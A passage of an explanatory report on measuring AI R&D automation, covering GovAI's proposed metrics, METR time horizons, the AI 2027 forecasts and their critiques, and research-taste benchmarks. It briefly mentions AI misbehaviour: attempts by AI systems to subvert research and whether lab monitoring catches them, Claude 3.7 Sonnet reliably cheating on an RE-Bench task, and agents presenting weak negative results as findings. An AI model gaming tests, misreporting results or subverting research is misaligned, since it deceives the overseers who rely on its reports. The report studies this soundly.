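In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI R&D and the consequences. Several of them worked at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They argue that benchmarks show AI getting closer to automating research but not how far it still has to go. Real projects have vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, last longer and require coordination with other work. Existing benchmarks also mostly test software engineering and do little to measure how well AI chooses research ideas. Some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, and models soon reach the top of the scale.

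Even a perfect benchmark would leave out the consequences that Chan and colleagues most want to measure. A score cannot show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, or how many AI-written errors get past human reviewers. Their list therefore includes counts of attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and tests of whether a lab's monitoring would catch them. Other metrics look for signs of automation in the ordinary running of a lab:

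| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of R&D spending | Compute takes a larger share of the budget | Bigger training runs, changes in chip prices, waste |
| Researchers' time | Less time on coding and experiments, more on directing AI and checking its work | New company priorities |
| Use of compute | More compute goes to AI agents working inside the lab | More efficient models, changes in customer demand |
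| Number of researchers | The lab needs fewer people | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger productivity gains | Novelty, changing expectations |
| AI permissions | AI may take important actions without human approval | Formal rules that differ from actual practice |

The capital share is compute spending divided by all R&D spending. If a lab spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, its capital share is 75%. Spending another $2 billion on a larger training run raises the share to 83%, even though AI is doing no more of the work. Researchers' time is harder to misread in this way, but tracking it would require software that watches employees' screens, which raises privacy problems. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each has weaknesses like these.

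The companies would have to collect most of the data, since they hold the payrolls, compute records and internal logs. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, because figures on compute use could reveal a company's strategy. Nonprofits and other outsiders could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, design surveys and build the time-tracking software. They could also help check the companies' figures, since a lab that feared regulation would have a reason to understate how much it had automated.

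Even with honest reporting, many of the metrics would record automation only after it had happened, and they could miss the most important change. If AI did nearly all the work but humans still had to set the direction of research, progress might hardly speed up. If AI then took over that last task, progress could accelerate greatly while the metrics barely moved. Newman and Greenblatt argued about this same bottleneck, which limits how much warning any measure of average automation can give.

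Chan and colleagues do not cite the AI 2027 scenario. They cite the AI Futures Model as one of several theoretical treatments of automated AI R&D, and they thank Lifland among the participants in a workshop and survey that informed the paper, so the link to AI 2027 is partial. They also recommend a January 2026 report on another workshop about automating AI R&D, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. Its authors include Newman, Greenblatt and AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen. The scenario's authors belong to the small community working out how to measure automation, but this is weaker evidence that AI 2027 prompted the research than a paper that took the scenario as its starting point would be.

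### Rival explanations

The labs' own commitments explain much of this work, and together with legal duties they would create a demand for better measurements even if AI 2027 had not been written. A company with a threshold for AI R&D has to find out whether its models have crossed it, which gets harder as they improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Chan and colleagues offer their metrics partly to companies in this position. They also point to a California law that requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

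The growing usefulness of coding agents better explains why interest rose when it did. Chan and colleagues open their paper with the labs' plans to automate research and with evidence that AI tools have spread: 47% of developers use them daily, and AI generates half of the new code at Google. Kwa later began another analysis with Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. There was much less automation to measure in 2023, but once AI writes much of a lab's code, people ask whether the lab is also making faster progress.

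The scenario may also have played a role. AI 2027 gave people a dated sequence of milestones to argue about, and its authors later built a model detailed enough for Kwa to simplify and criticise. The scenario explains that work much better than the labs' commitments or the spread of coding agents do.

But AI 2027 probably didn't set most of the agenda for measurement, because researchers haven't concentrated on what matters most to its forecast. Lifland thinks that a fast takeoff would come mainly from improvements in research taste, and that the most important number is how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. He told AXRP that this had "essentially" not been studied in public. Chan and colleagues describe one experiment that comes close. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues showed that AI could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in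 some cases beat human experts. But most benchmarks test software engineering, which is easier to score and is what the labs' products do.

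## Task time horizons and the forecast built on them

AI 2027's coding forecast depends heavily on METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task instead of a percentage score, so models from 2019 and 2026 can appear on the same chart.

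### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Longer tasks include writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and speeding up software for testing financial trades by a factor of 30 (eight hours).

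METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running code. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

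Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans time t, and β determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h / 4^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 12% of the time on 20-hour tasks.

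The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate halves with every additional h of task length. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the chance of completing a task ten times as long as h would be 0.1% instead of 12%. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of the 50% horizon, probably in part because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

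METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take people who have never seen the project before. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI works alone for two hours. A company's own engineers may also be faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times. A ten-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced maintainer between half an hour and two hours.

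### From seven months to about four

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's result in the same direction. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the date when models reach a given horizon would move by less than two years. Extending the trend put the first model with a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave a date of 2027, but it was based on only seven models.

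METR released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-4's estimated horizon went down while GPT-5's went up. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the choice of tasks explains some of the apparent acceleration. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

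In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models of late 2024, the best models were crossing the easier range, so some of the fast growth in those years may not be a good guide to later growth.

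| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
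| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows give METR's January 2026 estimates. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so its current figures differ somewhat.

### Where the test runs out of hard tasks

The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took less than three months and surprised even people who follow these measurements closely. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had predicted early in 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she acknowledged that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was already half that, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

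She had good reason not to, because METR can locate a horizon only if it has tasks that a model completes and longer ones that it fails. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability. The interval from 5 to 66 hours covers almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, so it is hard to tell whether progress sped up in early 2026.

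When METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours and has since warned on its results page that measurements above that length are unreliable. Metavert also notes that METR had no robust figure for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol.

*How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out a problem with small samples. The best models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks were in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a lab could have raised its score by training on similar work, even by accident.

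METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is based on tests of public models. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

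Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what a test can measure, but a test made mostly of tidy, automatically scored problems may still overstate what AI can do in a real workplace. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart or AI 2027 suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

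Applying METR's formula to the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is far below 16 hours, but the gap is about as large as expected if OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who already know the code. The implied doubling time is five months, not much longer than METR's.

The 80% horizon is a bigger problem for the AI 2027 forecast, which extrapolates 80% horizons and assumes that they double about as fast as 50% horizons. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Two ranges of task length are a weak basis for this estimate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 would imply.

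### What the expenditure horizon measures instead

A time horizon also leaves out the cost of the AI's work. Ord pointed out that if the cost of using the best agents grows faster than their time horizons, the agents become less competitive with human workers even as their horizons lengthen.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which applies to problems where people or AI agents keep improving a numerical score. An agent often makes more progress per dollar than a person at first, but it stops finding improvements sooner. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the person catches up. This budget includes AI use, human labour and computing power for experiments. Because the method uses the size of each improvement instead of a pass or fail, it can take fewer tests to distinguish between models.

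METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human labor, or $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

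Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026 and spent up to about $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The highest expenditure horizons were $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that about half to 60% of these gains came from changes worth adopting, and described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

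The dollar values depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so the agents' contribution was small under any of these assumptions. But the experiment tested agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do much better than either alone. The agents may also have seemed less capable than they were because earlier AI systems had already found some of the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR had not tested the newest generation of models, which could change the results.

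If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. METR (2026) suggests then comparing how much a human and an agent each cost to reach the same score.

### How the April 2025 forecast used horizons

Lifland and Jurkovic used the time horizon in the simpler of their two methods for dating the superhuman coder (SC). The other starts from research-engineering benchmarks, and Lifland gave it significantly more weight. The simpler method has four steps:

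1. Start from the best 80% horizon of March 2025, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the 80% horizon that an SC would need. Lifland's median was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
3. Calculate how long the horizon will take to grow that much. The median initial doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one.
4. Add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, then subtract about one because labs have better models than the public does.

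Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth in the third step is exponential, with every doubling taking equally long, and a 45% chance that it is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

An example shows how much this choice matters. In February 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. To reach one work-year, or 2,000 hours, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold, which takes 10.7 doublings. At four months each, that is 43 months, which leads to September 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the total is:

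4 × (1 − 0.9^10.7) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months

The date is then May 2028. The same calculation with Lifland and Jurkovic's starting point gives:

| Target horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

With superexponential growth, raising the target time horizon from 1.5 months of work to 10 years delayed the superhuman coder (SC) by only eight months, compared with 28 months under exponential growth. The simulation also included AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's median forecast from this method was August 2027.

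Lifland and Jurkovic's main reason to expect superexponential growth was that long tasks may have much in common. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn less to manage a two-month project than someone going from one-day to two-day projects. They also pointed to the faster doubling since 2024, though a one-time speedup, perhaps from new training methods, would produce the same pattern. On data up to March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up and reaches infinity in a finite time.

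### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published the most detailed criticism of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal's main objection was that the superexponential curve had little justification and produced strange results.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a thousandth of a second. In the example that starts from 70 minutes, the doublings take 40 months in total, so the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon before the exponential one reaches a work-year.

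Lifland answered that the chance of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon. Someone who entered a much shorter horizon would also have to lower that chance, since the argument about long tasks is weak for tasks of a few seconds. This is a fair defence of the original inputs, but it means the forecast depended on a judgement about when the superexponential curve should apply, which METR's data could not settle.

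titotal also wanted the curve to match the past. Run backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the superexponential curve reaches GPT-2's two-second horizon in mid-2017, almost two years before GPT-2 came out. An exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time misses by about two years in the other direction, because the average doubling had taken nearly seven months. Neither curve describes the whole history, and Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen their doubling time partly to reflect the recent acceleration. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

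The complaint about the published graph was easier to settle. The AI 2027 team had circulated a chart showing METR's results alongside a steeply rising superexponential curve. titotal pointed out that this was not the curve in the published model, though readers would naturally assume it was. Lifland accepted that the team should have made the difference clear. He still considered the model the least bad one available, and thought that publishing it had at least let others find its flaws. *The practical value of flawed models* took a similar view, although its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to almost zero when trying out the code.

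Lifland had revised the model shortly before the critique appeared, in response to other feedback. The new version made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which delayed the median by about five months. Better treatment of diminishing returns to research added another 13 months. Together with smaller changes, these revisions moved this method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. titotal thought the revision fixed some of the problems but left most in place.

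In December 2025 the authors disclosed another mistake, which was that their code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the SC arrived. In their example, the AI R&D progress multiplier should have been 1.87 halfway to the milestone, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the error had made the median about nine months too early. They also added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

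### Does any finite horizon amount to full coding automation?

Even a perfect measurement of the trend would not establish when coding will be automated, because nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs. Lifland's 80% interval for that horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a range of about 14 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is more than four and a half years of progress.

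Lifland first guessed that an SC would have to complete real projects that take the best engineers six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks have clearer goals than real work, and because the people METR timed were less skilled than the best engineers and unfamiliar with the projects. Jurkovic thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could already automate much of AI R&D with a little help from people.

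The lower figure is easier to defend if large projects can be split up. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a long task on its scale is one that is hard to divide. Engineers routinely break a year's work into smaller pieces, and an AI with a one-month horizon might handle all of them. But deciding how to divide the work is part of an engineer's job, so an SC would have to be good at that too.

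Matching people on METR's scale is not enough to replace engineers at AI companies. The human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they often failed at the longer tasks. Public models passed that horizon in 2025 without replacing those engineers.

An AI could outperform every engineer at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon. METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it beats a human, so the horizon remains finite if success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* raised a more basic doubt about whether human time is a sensible unit for all kinds of difficulty, since some problems need an insight that more hours may not provide.

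The horizon is also an average over many kinds of task, while an SC has to match the best engineer at all the coding involved in AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A lab would still need engineers for the kinds of coding its AI did badly, however long the average horizon became.

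## Research-engineering benchmarks

To forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive, Lifland prefers a method that starts from RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering benchmark. Benchmarks of this kind give an agent working code, a computer with AI chips and a metric to improve.

### How RE-Bench works

In one RE-Bench task, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The agent has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. It can rewrite the code, run it and check its score as often as it likes. METR scales the scores so that the starting code gets 0, a strong solution written in advance gets 1, and anything faster gets more than 1.

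Wijk and colleagues at METR built seven of these environments and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

Human experts start slowly because they have to understand the problem first. Their median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. Agents started trying things immediately and ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three for the experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and seeing what helped.

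By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 on the five tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic kept for their forecast, counting the best of several attempts. They dropped one task because a model could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

Two OpenAI benchmarks cover other parts of the work. MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, which lets it compare agents with many human entrants. At its release in October 2024, the best agent won at least a bronze medal in 17% of the competitions. PaperBench, from April 2025, asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The best agent originally tested scored 21%. On three of the papers, human researchers scored 41% after 48 hours of work.

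The models behind those scores are long out of date. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have since beaten expert results on several automatically scored tasks, including training small language models.

### The "benchmarks and gaps" forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic first predicted when AI would saturate RE-Bench, which they defined as an average score of 1.5 at no more than the cost of human work. They estimated that the best human would average about 1.5 in eight hours, and that only around 5% of human attempts score that high. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

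An AI at that level could still be far from a superhuman coder (SC). A top RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code in files that total about 500, and the agent has clear instructions and a score to guide it. The forecasters therefore listed the differences between the benchmark and real work at an AI company, and estimated how many months AI would need to overcome each one at the 2024 pace of progress. Each requirement adds to the earlier ones, so an AI that works without feedback must also handle large codebases and month-long projects.

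| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take people about a month, changing up to 10,000 lines | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
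| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

*Median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.*

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. As in the time-horizon method, AI's help with research and the labs' head start over public models shorten this time. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028. In May 2025 he moved it to March 2030, mainly because he had improved the treatment of diminishing returns.

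Listing the gaps makes the forecast easier to criticise than a single guess at the time horizon an SC needs would be. The estimates for time horizon and for cost and speed start from measured trends, but the one for feedback loops is mostly intuition. Lifland guessed that an AI without repeated scoring would be set back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer, then kept only 10% to 50% of the result because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would already have many of the necessary skills. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months.

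Lifland later found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it raises the estimate from 6.9 months to about 9 months using RE-Bench data, or 23 months using Epoch AI's data on falling prices. The forecasters also noted that no existing benchmark could show when AI had crossed each gap, so later evidence about the gaps is only indirect.

### What Anthropic measures on its own models

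Anthropic gives every model it releases a task much like the RE-Bench example. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

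Claude's result is therefore far beyond what a person does in a working day, although a specialist given a month might also get well past a 4x speedup. It does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's largest training runs 52 times faster, because engineers have presumably already removed the easy-to-fix inefficiencies from code that is so expensive to run.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in real coding sessions with its staff. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. One such session dealt with a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude identified the debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two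 hours, which would normally take two or three days.

These sessions involve the company's own code and problems, so they are some of the best evidence on the gaps for engineering complexity and specialisation. They suggest that both gaps had narrowed considerably by mid-2026. However, the 76% comes from problems that staff choose to give Claude, not from a fixed test. The mix of problems changes from month to month, and another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded.

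Anthropic calls a benchmark saturated when models score close to 100%, and applies the term to two public ones. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded at this about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Near the top of the scale, a better model can score only slightly higher than a good one. The training-code task has no maximum score, so researchers can still use it to rank models. But Claude passed the human reference point long ago, and a rise from 50 to 100 times would be little evidence of whether it could replace a researcher.

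### Tests of research taste

High scores on these tasks could come from good research taste or from fast, accurate coding. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste separately, ranked papers by how quickly they gained citations and tested whether models could predict which approaches would prove useful. Citations are easy to count, but they also reflect which topics are in fashion.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published by P-Zero Research, measures experimental results instead. The model being tested decides which experiments to run but writes no code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The first model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks are secret, but they include selecting training data and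 making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same coding model, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with an expert cost $9,123, including pay. These results are encouraging for the cost part of the cost-and-speed gap, but they don't measure whether a model can work 30 times faster.

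The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3 months after that. The quality of their final solutions, measured against the expert's score, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The trends can differ because late in a run, when improvements are rare, a slightly better solution can take many hours of computing to reach. The multiplier is more useful for predicting research that is short of chips, but the slower growth in solution quality is evidence against reading the three-month doubling as a general leap in research ability.

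When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, its estimated chance that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a given gain in general capability improves taste as much in research on huge clusters as in research on one chip.

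In another test, directly relevant to the feedback-loops gap, they withheld the scoring method on four tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. If it is real, losing the score sets a model back about one doubling, or 14 months of progress at the 2024 pace that the AI 2027 forecasters used. That is closer to FutureSearch's 18 months than to Lifland's 6 or Jurkovic's 3, although an AI that could already manage month-long projects might lose less.

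An AI classifier examined 540 of the models' solutions and found no component that was missing from the existing literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. The experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for inventing a method to be worthwhile. The experts had a clearer advantage in handling random variation. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

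TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by having models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so most of the scores can't be distinguished from guessing.

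The human standard is also weak. Estimated agreement was only 53% before the researchers discussed their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly held preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may have agreed on the wrong one.

Anthropic tested smaller decisions by taking 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice while working with Claude, and having various models propose a next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out rated the model's proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The increase shows that Claude's judgement improved between November 2025 and April 2026, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic selected only moments when they had chosen poorly.

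### Why saturation does not mean automation

The AI 2027 forecasters did not expect an AI that saturated RE-Bench to automate research. Jurkovic thought algorithmic progress would then be only 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. They imagined agents that could sometimes work alone for hours but needed a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

In RE-Bench, TasteVal and Anthropic's training-code test, people chose the problem and the measure of success in advance. The same is true of one of the most impressive demonstrations of automated research so far. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. Anthropic scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers.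 Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks that had no automatic score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, rating one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

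The agents completed all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

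Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents' software was probably not the main problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one question while using OpenAI's own coding tool.

On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to that of the best human experts. It chose experiments almost as efficiently as an expert when it had a score to improve, but did poorly when it had to decide for itself what would answer the question. Opus 5.5's multiplier is nearly three times as high, so newer models may also do better on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of these models.

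How much this weakness matters depends on how much AI progress comes from problems with a clear score. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart, that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to make AI systems more efficient quickly, because efficiency is easy to check. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, a position they acknowledge they are known for.

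Anthropic has the stronger case for coding and for making existing methods more efficient, and AI 2027 counts more efficient training as algorithmic progress. But even efficiency gains are easy to check only on a small scale. A lab must also test whether they hold in a much larger model, and it can run only a few tests of that size. The method that Claude's agents found for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models.

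## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up developers and researchers

Most benchmarks measure what AI can do by itself. Researchers can estimate how much AI speeds up the people who use it by timing them with and without it, or by asking them. METR did both in a randomised trial in early 2025. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

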